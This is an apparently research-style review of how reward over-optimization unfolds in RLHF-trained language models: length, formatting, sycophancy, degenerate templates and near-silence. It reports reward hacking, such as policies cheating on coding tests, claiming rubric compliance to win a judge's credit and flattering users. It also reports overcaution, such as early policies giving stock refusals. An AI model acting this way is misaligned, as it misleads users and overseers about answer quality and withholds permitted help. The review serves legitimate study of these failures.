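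Human preference data also gives no clear reason to expect sycophancy to start later than length. Sharma and colleagues tested 23 features of answers in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how far answers validated the user's claims in three datasets. When two answers differed on this scale, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is close to the 56% to 63% that *A Long Way to Go* found for longer answers.

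A preference for agreement affects fewer comparisons than a preference for length does. Almost every pair of answers differs in length, but even among exchanges in which the user made a claim, answers differed in agreeableness in only 30% to 60% of comparisons. A reward model could therefore learn to value agreement about as strongly as length, and its preference for agreement would still change the average answer more slowly than its preference for length.

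Much of this preference was also for agreement with true claims, which is not sycophancy. For false claims about moral or personal matters, more agreeable answers had an advantage of 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 points in Anthropic's data, but a disadvantage of 2 points in Community Alignment. Reward models trained on these datasets could therefore initially push a policy in different directions.

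### Timing against length and formatting

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* places sycophancy at a "higher semantic level" than verbosity, referring to the kind of feature that a policy exploits. It gives no measurements of when each behavior appears, so this ranking does not establish that sycophancy comes later.

The closest thing to a timed comparison is the experiment in which Wang and colleagues planted biases in a language-model judge. On instruction-following tasks, the policy exploited the bias toward self-praise after the bias toward a set format, whichever thresholds the team used. But self-praise compliments the answer rather than the user, and the bias toward phrases of blessing is arguably closer to flattery. On health questions, the policy exploited that bias before any other, but it never did so on instruction-following tasks.

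The team used a behavior's association with good answers to explain its onset time, and that association also differs between these two cases. In the first 60 steps on health questions, the odds of self-praise were a little over half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, while the odds of a blessing were about equal in both. Friendly language may therefore spread early where it suits the task. Because these onsets come from separate runs, they are only indirect evidence of the order within a single run.

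Beigi and colleagues measured both sycophancy and length, but in separate experiments and only at the end of training. Their results still allow a rough check of which rises first, because they ran PPO with and without a KL penalty. If length usually rises well before sycophancy, the policy trained with the penalty, which holds it closer to its starting point, should show most of the growth in length but less of the growth in sycophancy.

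| Model | Share of the rise in sycophancy that remained under the KL penalty | Share of the rise in length that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58% | 60% |

The shares are almost the same, so these runs give no sign that the length effect appears before sycophancy. But two end points are weak evidence about timing, and the sycophancy and length experiments may have differed in other ways.

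Another of the team's results suggests that sycophancy can increase after a policy learns a different exploit. When they trained a policy on coding tasks, it learned to cheat on the tests, and its sycophancy rose by 22.5% even though nothing in the training rewarded agreement. This spillover sped up after the cheating leveled off. If padding had the same effect in chat, sycophancy would tend to rise after length for reasons unrelated to how highly the reward model scored sycophancy.

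The link between length and sycophancy is uncertain. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Beigi and colleagues for evidence that a policy exploiting one also increases the other, but its own measurements on language models' answers associate sycophancy with shorter responses. In the paper's GRPO experiments, penalizing length made answers shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Controlling length can therefore produce a fault that would not otherwise have appeared by that point in training, so an experiment that controlled length could not establish the natural order.

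The record of the best-known case of sycophancy in a released model has the same gap. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined the reward signal from users' ratings with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in the company's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

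OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but their main concern was a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. People inside the company therefore noticed the change in style before the sycophancy. Because OpenAI published no measurements from successive checkpoints, we cannot tell whether the model also changed in that order.

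## Whether incoherent text comes last

Practitioners describe repetitive or incoherent text as the final stage of over-optimization, and experiments on summarization fit this description. Policies wrote longer but readable summaries at moderate KL divergence and a garbled template at more than ten times that divergence. But text can break down in several ways, some of which need very little divergence. In one experiment, a policy learned to output nothing within 20 nats of its reference policy. Other runs broke down because training became unstable, and the reward model's score then collapsed along with quality.

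### A template in place of a summary

The best-known examples come from Stiennon and colleagues. Under the heaviest optimization in their sweep over β, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. The paper prints eight summaries from a policy about 250 nats from its reference, next to human-written summaries of the same posts. For a post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote that the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and finished with "pls halp".

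All eight summaries follow one formula. In each, someone stubbornly or obsessively does something "despite" a reason not to, with three question marks, and this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, "thoghtwise". Each then has an insult about somebody's behavior, always with the same swear word, and a plea for help. Only the people, the complaint and the affected parts of life change much from post to post. Six of the eight summaries also add an attempted compromise that none of the human-written versions mention. Even so, Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries convey the rough gist of each post.

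A divergence of 250 nats is very large for such short text. The task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so the divergence averaged at least 5 nats per token. That makes a typical token about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy. Best-of-n would need around 10^109 samples to reach the same divergence. By comparison, the two policies in the team's main results were 14 and 18 nats from their references.

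Those two policies already wrote summaries close to the length limit, and labelers rated their coherence highly. Longer summaries had therefore appeared by 18 nats, while the known garbled summaries come from a policy at 250 nats. This fits the reported order only loosely, because the main policies trained against newer reward models than the policy that wrote the garbled summaries. All the over-optimized samples also come from that one policy, so they do not show how early the template began. With that policy's reward model, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the divergence from 3.8 to 19 nats, so a modest further cut in β might have raised it much further.

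The length limit may also have made the breakdown happen earlier, because a summarizer that has reached 48 tokens can only raise its score by changing its words, while a chat policy can keep raising its score by padding its answers.

### Why the summaries begged for help

The plea for help probably began as a useful feature. About two-thirds of the Reddit posts in the training data concerned relationships, and many writers wanted advice. The team told labelers to check whether a summary served the same purpose as the post. Four of the eight human-written summaries accordingly include a question. The over-optimized policy ended every summary with a plea, whether or not it suited the post.

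Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their reward models overvalued requests for advice. They took human-written summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, then added "What should I do?" to each. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original summary only 34.3% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it 74.5% of the time.

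The small reward model in this test was probably not the one that produced the template. The garbled policy was trained against the third version of the small model, which learned from about 47,000 comparisons. The tests appear to use the fourth and final version, which learned from those comparisons and about 18,000 more. Roughly 12,000 of the new comparisons included summaries from policies trained against the third version, so labelers had a chance to correct its mistakes. If the fourth version still favored a needless plea about two times in three, the third version probably favored it at least as often, though the published results do not confirm this directly.

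The larger reward model was worse at detecting repetition. It scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the small model. Heavy optimization against the large model might therefore have produced repetition instead of pleas, as the run-specific view would predict. Neither model was especially good at detecting disorder. When the team shuffled the first three sentences of a post, the small model scored the original order higher 68.1% of the time and the large model 75.5%.

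### Four ways for text to break down

Degenerate text takes at least four forms, which differ in how much divergence they are likely to need.

| Form | What the answers look like | Likely divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | The same phrase over and over | Low once the loop has started |
| Stock template | One formula for every prompt | Low for ordinary wording, high for odd wording |
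| Meaningless text | Rewarded words strung together | High, since most words are unexpected |
| Near-silence | Empty or almost empty replies | Low once the silence has started |

An answer's divergence is summed over its tokens, so it depends on how improbable each token is under the reference policy. A strange misspelling usually adds several nats. The tenth repetition of a phrase adds very little, because language models assign high probability to continuing a repeated pattern. Stiennon and colleagues mention that beam search, which looks for highly probable text, can produce repetition without any reward model. The argument that broken text comes last assumes that the reference policy almost never produces it. This is more likely to be true of misspelled templates and meaningless text than of loops and empty answers.

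In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters produced meaningless text after PPO training against a learned reward model. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and defense, it replied with phrases such as "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". Meaningless text can outscore good answers when a reward model responds more to individual words than to what they mean together.

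*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* also reports that, in this setting, a judge model preferred the policy's answers to those of its starting model only 0.4% of the time after one pass through the training prompts, although the policy's answers were more than twice as long. A policy trained against a different reward model, designed to separate quality from length, wrote the longest answers of all, about four times the starting length, and never beat the starting model in the same test. These runs ended with both extreme length and an almost complete loss of quality, but the training curves track scores and win rates, not length, so they cannot show which came first.

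With different preference data, the same starting model gave a readable but useless answer. Asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it described beaches and hotels at length without comparing prices. The researchers picked both answers as illustrations, so the examples are weak evidence that the data determined the kind of failure.

The KL penalty gave little protection against meaningless text in the first of these experiments, where β was 0.005. With that β, if a garbled answer scored 0.14 points higher than a plain one, the optimal policy would favor it even if the reference model gave it a trillionth of the plain answer's probability. If meaningless text was slow to appear, the more likely reason is that the policy rarely sampled it. A policy could still reach such text gradually by adding rewarded words one at a time to a readable answer.

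Stock phrases can take over an answer without making it incoherent. This may have happened in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, which describes an apology exploit that ended in collapse. The case study includes no step count, divergence or sample answer, so the final text may have been garbled or merely apologetic. Lambert lists excessive apology alongside sycophancy, which practitioners place before incoherent text. In the case study, excessive apology was the last behavior reported before the collapse.

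The same researchers also sorted a policy's answers by hand into normal and over-optimized ones, and compared the activations they produced in a language model. The over-optimized answers were slightly less alike than the normal ones, with an average similarity of 0.67 against 0.75. This suggests that the over-optimized answers did not all follow one template, since that should have made them more alike than the normal ones, but activations are only a rough guide to wording.

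### Silence within 20 nats

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a policy could change within a fixed amount of divergence. The experiment used 256-token conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, a model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's reference policy. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward.

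The team first tried an ordinary KL penalty. Once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. The team therefore built a policy that could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty replies take up little space, so the teacher could collect many of these scores in one conversation. It switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small to guarantee silence, but the teacher still used almost all of it to make silence more likely. Cohen and colleagues based these findings on three runs at each budget, after discarding a fourth 10-nat run in which the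 teacher had earned much less reward.

Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, the reference policy also gave further empty replies a high probability, so they added almost no divergence. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the divergence budget, silence stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching above the trained policy's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

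These budgets are close to the 14 and 18 nats that separated the best summarization policies from their references. A similar divergence produced better summaries in one experiment and near-silence in another, so the total alone is a poor guide to whether text has broken down. The near-silent policy diverged by less than 0.1 nats per token averaged over the conversation, compared with at least 5 for the garbled summaries.

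The order was probably different too, because this reward favored short replies and gave the teacher little incentive to pad them. However, the experiment differed from ordinary RLHF in ways that encouraged silence. The classifier was not trained on comparisons between answers, and the teacher could earn a new reward after every exchange. An RLHF policy usually receives one score for a finished answer, so it cannot gain by fitting in more empty replies.

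### When the reward model's score also falls

In some runs, the policy produces nonsense and its reward score falls. If the policy produced nonsense because the reward model scores it highly, the score should stay high. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* compared three algorithms on four starting models, using learned reward models and a dataset of dialogues. PPO and the simpler, related A2C both train a critic (an extra model that predicts future reward), while GRPO does not.

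The table shows the approximate training step at which each problem began. "Gap" means the reward model's score rose without a matching gain in win rate, as judged by GPT-5-nano. "Collapse" means the score then fell sharply.

| Starting model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gap from 10,000 | Gap from 15,000, collapse from 17,000 | Slight gap late in training |
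| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Gap from 1,500, collapse from 2,600 | Gap by 3,000, collapse from 3,400 | Slight gap from 3,400 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gap from 1,600, collapse from 2,500 | Neither | Gap from 1,700 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Neither | Neither | Neither |

In all four runs that collapsed, a gap between reward and quality had opened first. This is some of the best evidence that breakdown comes late. But the policy lost reward as well as quality when it collapsed, so the collapse was not a further stage of exploiting the reward model. All four runs used a critic. The researchers suggest that very large rewards make the critic's predictions unreliable, which leads to overly large and erratic changes to the policy.

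One tested remedy replaces the score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of an answer from the reference policy. The new reward cannot exceed 1, however highly the reward model scores an answer. None of the four runs collapsed with this change, which supports the view that over-optimization and the final collapse are separate defects. They appear to have partly different causes, although the same high scores may contribute to both.

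A policy's score can collapse without its text becoming gibberish. With the smaller Gemma model and A2C, the score fell from about 5.5 to 1.7, but the policy still won 40% of comparisons with its starting model. A policy that wrote only nonsense would have lost almost all of them. For the larger Gemma model, the win rate fell to zero under both PPO and A2C, which is more consistent with broken text. The published samples are not labeled by step, so we cannot tell from them what these policies were writing.

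GRPO has a different weakness once answers become alike. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that, late in training, reward models often give nearly identical scores to all the answers in a group. Because GRPO divides scores by the group's standard deviation, it can turn tiny, accidental differences into full-sized updates that reinforce some answers more or less at random. This could push a policy from a stable template into incoherent text, though the GRPO runs in the table show no such collapse.

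### Rewards calculated by rules

The policies in these examples trained against learned scores, from either reward models or a sentiment classifier. Many practitioners' accounts of collapse instead come from training with programmed rules, such as checks on a final answer. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. That is a long period of over-optimization, but the figure does not show whether or when the text became unreadable.

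A policy's choices can also narrow much earlier. Verma describes a search agent whose entropy, a measure of how varied those choices are, collapsed at step 30. The guide's list of symptoms includes entropy that "collapses, then explodes". A policy makes nearly the same choices every time when its entropy is very low, and chooses almost at random when its entropy is very high. Repetition and gibberish could therefore be successive stages of the same run rather than a single final stage.

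The meaningless filler in *Chart-RVR* and the initial repetition in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, two of the clearest cases of early broken text, also come from rule-based rewards. Training later removed the repetition, so a researcher who saw only the first few steps would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of further optimization.

Rules may allow incoherent text earlier than learned reward models do, because they check so little of an answer. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, a formula that counts word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than under any of their learned reward models. They measured labelers' preferences and did not track incoherence, so the result is evidence that a crude rule damages quality earlier, but not necessarily that it produces incoherent text earlier.

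## How far the order holds across reward models, tasks and laboratories

When a policy trains against people's general preferences between chat answers, its answers tend to become longer and more heavily formatted early on. This pattern doesn't hold for every reward. Policies rewarded only for factual support write less, and some of Anthropic's early policies became overcautious because they over-optimized for harmlessness. Few studies timed more than one fault in the same run, so the research is better evidence of which behaviors a reward encourages than of the order in which they appear.

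### Changing the reward model

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model against three reward models, all based on human comparisons. They built one from English comparisons on general, scientific and programming questions, and another from comparisons in 13 other languages. The third was an earlier reward model that served as a baseline. The table gives averages for answers to 1,024 realistic prompts.

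| | Starting model | English reward model | Baseline reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (characters) | 3,790 | 13,133 | 4,154 | 3,607 |
| Headings | 0.6 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Bold markers | 5.7 | 25.3 | 14.1 | 5.7 |
| List items | 11.0 | 29.0 | 18.3 | 9.6 |

With the English reward model, answers became about 3.5 times as long and used more bold, headings and list items. With the baseline, length grew by only 10%, while the use of bold more than doubled. With the multilingual reward model, answers became slightly shorter and had fewer list items but more headings. The baseline and multilingual results count against a general rule that length increases first, because some formatting increased with little or no growth in length.

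The training data probably explains this difference. Preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones in the English data. In the multilingual data, they were only 4% longer but had 3.6 times as many headings. Tests of the two new reward models fit this explanation. Each model chose the correct answer about 85% of the time when both answers were concise. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy fell to 60% for the English model and 78% for the multilingual model. A developer who ran this test before training the policies could have predicted which one would write longer answers, in line with the run-specific view.

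However, the runs differed in other ways. The English policy came from step 430, while the other two came from steps 90 and 100 and used a learning rate 2.5 times as high. Each run used prompts from its own reward model's training data. The comparison between the baseline and multilingual policies is less confounded because they had the same learning rate and similar step counts.

Some of the added material may have been useful. Language-model judges gave the English policy the highest overall score of the three on every benchmark, though such judges tend to favor long answers. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based notation, this policy added a guide to the notation, software recommendations and composing tips. The researchers argue that beginners may value these extras.

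In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then turned each into a reward model using the same preference data. The reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons. But when the team trained dialogue policies against them with PPO, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50% under only three of the five. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. A developer could not have predicted which policies would adopt lists from the data or the reward models' accuracy.

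Length was more consistent across reward models. In a summarization experiment, all five led to much longer summaries. But as training went on, their rankings of a policy's summaries became less similar. Early behaviors may therefore be more consistent across reward models than later ones.

### Changing what the reward measures

Eisenstein and colleagues also compared tasks. Training for helpful dialogue increased the use of lists. Training for summary quality, with an average of the five reward models, doubled both the length of summaries and their overlap with the original post. Training for factual consistency quickly made summaries shorter and left them with fewer numbers. The team plotted these changes against training steps but did not compare when each began. They chose which features to plot by looking for the most dramatic changes in the trained policies.

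In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed only the reward and kept the starting model, prompts and training settings fixed. One reward gave an answer a point if every sentence in it had support, and nothing otherwise. Another used a checklist of the information a good answer should contain, without checking whether the claims were true. The table gives the average number of factual sentences per answer.

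| Reward | Qwen, 4 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 19.4 |
| Factual support only | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 36.0 | 34.5 |

In early runs with the Llama model, answers became much shorter within a few steps under the support-only reward, which the researchers explain by noting that saying less is the safest way to avoid unsupported claims. They then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, so the figures in the table may understate the shortening. For the Qwen model, the share of answers with no unsupported sentence rose from 21% to 41% under the support-only reward and fell to 10% under the checklist. The same starting model can become terse or pad its answers with unsupported claims, depending on the reward.

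Eisenstein and colleagues saw the same shrinkage with an older, smaller model and a different training algorithm. Here the behavior carried over between laboratories, but it was the opposite of what practitioners describe.

Adding one term to a reward can also remove a stage from the sequence. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) trained three models to write step-by-step instructions, using a judge to check for mistakes that would prevent success. When the reward included a term for matching the length of a reference answer, the models' answers stayed close to that length. Without the term, they grew to as much as 1.34 to 1.53 times the reference length, even though the task specified the number of steps. Repetition also depends on the reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the repetition rate rose under the standard training but fell from 11.5 to 7.5 under a version with pairwise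 comparisons and a curriculum.

Some degenerate behaviors are too specific to fit into a general sequence. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes two 200-step experiments with versions of the same 35-billion-parameter model. One policy trained on psychologists' preferences between counseling replies, and the share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The other trained on readers' preferences between stories, and by the end almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic". In both experiments, scores on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The experiments differed in both reward model and task, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

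### Different laboratories

At Anthropic, the most noticeable early fault was excessive caution. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of the company's early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Practitioners describe excessive caution as an early fault and place degenerate text last, but these policies showed both at once, because repeating a single formula across many prompts is a form of degenerate text.

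Bai and colleagues believe they over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. A refusal earns a good harmlessness score and is easy to learn. The data made the problem worse, because workers on the harmlessness task had picked the more harmful of two answers. The reward model could learn from these choices what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request would look like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

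When the researchers scored one policy separately on harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, its harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were still typical. A policy can therefore be over-optimized on some prompts while still improving on others, in which case its step number or KL divergence doesn't correspond to a single stage of a sequence.

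DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes another symptom. DeepSeek combined programmed rewards for reasoning tasks with a learned reward for helpfulness. As the helpfulness reward rose, the model's performance on programming contests fell, so DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had matched preferred and rejected answers for length in the reward model's training data, which may have weakened the incentive for padding. Its account of the problem includes no description of how the answers looked and no measurements of their length or formatting.

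DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, from 1 to 0.7 for that stage. Higher temperatures had produced incoherent text. A laboratory that kept the temperature at 1 might therefore have seen incoherence earlier, even with the same reward and amount of training.

Laboratories also start from different policies. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two starting points for the same science tasks. One policy learned by imitating answers that a teacher model wrote to satisfy the grading rubric. The other learned through on-policy distillation, training on its own answers with guidance from a teacher. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's for describing their own correctness or compliance with the rubric. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit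 for such claims alone, the first policy's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed.

A shared starting model may explain faults that recur across reward models. In *RLAR* (2026), policies trained from one Qwen model against three different reward models all scored zero on a set of mathematics problems. Each policy had adopted a single answer format for every problem, but this set required a different one. The reward models could all encourage that format, which would support a common order, or the starting model could have favored it already.

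### The cases side by side

The table combines these cases with other recorded ones. It leaves out runs rewarded only by programmed rules. Some of those runs produced meaningless or repetitive text early on.

| Source | Reward | Task | First behavior seen | Last behavior seen | Timing measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Learned from human comparisons | Summarization | Longer summaries | Garbled template | No, separate policies |
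| *A Long Way to Go* | Learned from human comparisons | General questions | Longer answers | No other reported | No |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Learned, for helpfulness | Dialogue | More lists | No other reported | Yes, for lists |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Learned, for summary quality | Summarization | Longer summaries, more copying | No other reported | Plotted, but no onsets given |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Learned, for factual consistency | Summarization | Shorter summaries, fewer numbers | No other reported | Plotted, but no onsets given |
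| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Learned from English comparisons | Chat | Longer answers, more formatting | Collapse, in a run with a higher learning rate | Only for the collapse |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Learned from multilingual comparisons | Chat | More headings | No other reported | No |
| *From Refuse to Richness* | Factual support | Long answers | Shorter answers | No other reported | Roughly |
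| Bai and colleagues | Learned, for helpfulness and harmlessness | Dialogue | Overcautious stock reply | No other reported | No |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Learned preferences plus rules | General and reasoning tasks | Worse programming | No other reported | Yes, for programming |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* | Learned from psychologists' preferences | Counseling | Replies opening with "Okay" | No other timed | Yes, for this habit |
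| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 2's reward model | Dialogue | Biased feedback, mimicry | No other reported | Yes, for sycophancy |
| OpenAI | Several signals, including user ratings | Chat | Change in tone | Sycophancy | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | Sentiment classifier | Teaching conversations | Near-silence | No other reported | No |
| *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* | Learned | Dialogue | Rising score without better answers | Collapse of the score | Yes |
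| Wang and colleagues | Judge with planted biases | Instruction following | Particular words | Self-praise | Yes, in separate runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Judge with planted biases | Health questions | Phrases of blessing | Self-praise | Yes, in separate runs |

Longer answers come first, or tie for first, in four rows, all with reward models trained on broad human judgments of quality. Shorter or empty answers come first in three rows, where the policy could earn reward by saying little. What the reward measures therefore seems to be a better predictor of whether answers lengthen or shorten than the laboratory or the model.

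Only *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* timed both the first and last entries within the same runs. Its first entry is a gap between score and quality, which any of the behaviors could cause. No row gives a timed order for any two faults on the practitioners' list. The evidence that incoherent text comes late is more consistent, because the garbled template and the collapses appear only as last entries, but few of these studies trained long enough, or looked closely enough, to find such text.

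### Why divergences and step counts don't line up

KL divergence doesn't put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on a common scale. When Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 64 answers, the policy stayed within 3.2 nats of the reference. Reinforcement learning moved it much further, and a larger reward model's scores fell as training continued, which did not happen with best-of-n. Even at the same divergence, the two methods would differ, because best-of-n only selects among complete answers written by the reference policy, whereas reinforcement learning can change many token probabilities, including some that have no effect on the reward.

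KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a policy that differs from its reference by 0.05 nats per token differs by 5 nats over a 100-token answer and by 20 nats over a 400-token answer. A researcher who plots behaviors against KL divergence could mistake this effect of length for heavier optimization.

The reference policy may change too. In the first stage of training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured only the drift since the last replacement, not the full distance from the starting model.

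Training steps are no easier to compare, because developers change settings during a run. While training an earlier model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and the average length jumped. The word "wait", which the model used when reconsidering its work, also became much more common after about step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as a sign that the model learns different kinds of reflection at different stages, but the higher length limit may have contributed.

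### Why rare behaviors seem to start later

Suppose an experimenter collects one answer to each of 500 prompts from the reference policy and from each later checkpoint. In the reference policy's answers, 30% have a closing summary and 1% contain flattery. The reward model adds one point for each behavior. Under the formula for the ideal policy, the odds of both grow from the start at the same rate. The table shows when a standard test at the 5% significance level would have an 80% chance of detecting each increase.

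| Behavior | Starting rate | Expected number in 500 answers | Rate needed for detection | Tilt strength λ at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing summary | 30% | 150 | 38% | 0.37 |
| Flattery | 1% | 5 | 3.7% | 1.3 |

Flattery seems to need about 3.5 times as much optimization, although neither behavior began to grow before the other. Detecting flattery at λ = 0.37, when the summaries become detectable, would require about 9,500 prompts. An experiment with a few hundred prompts could therefore reproduce the practitioners' order, with common faults before rare ones, even if all the faults began to grow at the same time.

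Testing many checkpoints can produce false onsets, because the first significant increase in a behavior may be due to chance. With 5 behaviors and 40 checkpoints, the experimenter runs 200 tests, and about five will show a significant increase even if nothing changes. Requiring an increase to persist over several checkpoints would remove most of these false onsets, but it would also delay the detection of real ones.

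### What researchers never see

Laboratories try to stop or repair a run before its answers become useless. DeepSeek limited its use of preference rewards, Bai and colleagues cut some unstable runs short, and MiniMax recalibrated its reward model while training *MiniMax-M1*. These precautions make late faults look rarer than they would under uninterrupted training.

Early stopping also affects the NVIDIA comparison. At the higher learning rate, a run with the English reward model collapsed around step 140, so the team switched to a lower rate. They trained the multilingual policy at the higher rate but used the checkpoint from step 90. Its answers looked stable, but the English run had not yet collapsed by that step either, so we can't tell whether the multilingual reward model would have prevented a collapse or only delayed it.

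Limits on answer length can also hide changes, because once answers reach the limit, an experimenter can't see whether the incentive for length is still growing. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO and one method of combining reward models both produced answers close to the maximum length, while a more conservative method of combining them produced shorter ones.

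A study also reports only the faults its researchers look for. *HelpSteer3-Preference* counts characters and formatting but not flattery, while most sycophancy studies don't track length. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* comes closer to an open search. Every five steps, a language model reviews 32 training answers and their scores for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes a penalty for one. This search found 20 patterns in the counseling experiment. More than 90% of the final replies from the policy trained without penalties showed at least one of them.

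Even this search finds common patterns first. It requires examples from at least two prompts, so a pattern that appears in 30% of answers is almost certain to qualify in any given search, while a pattern that appears in 1% has about a 4% chance. It also adds at most one penalty at a time. When the search identifies a pattern therefore depends on when the policy adopted it, how common it is, and what else the search has found.
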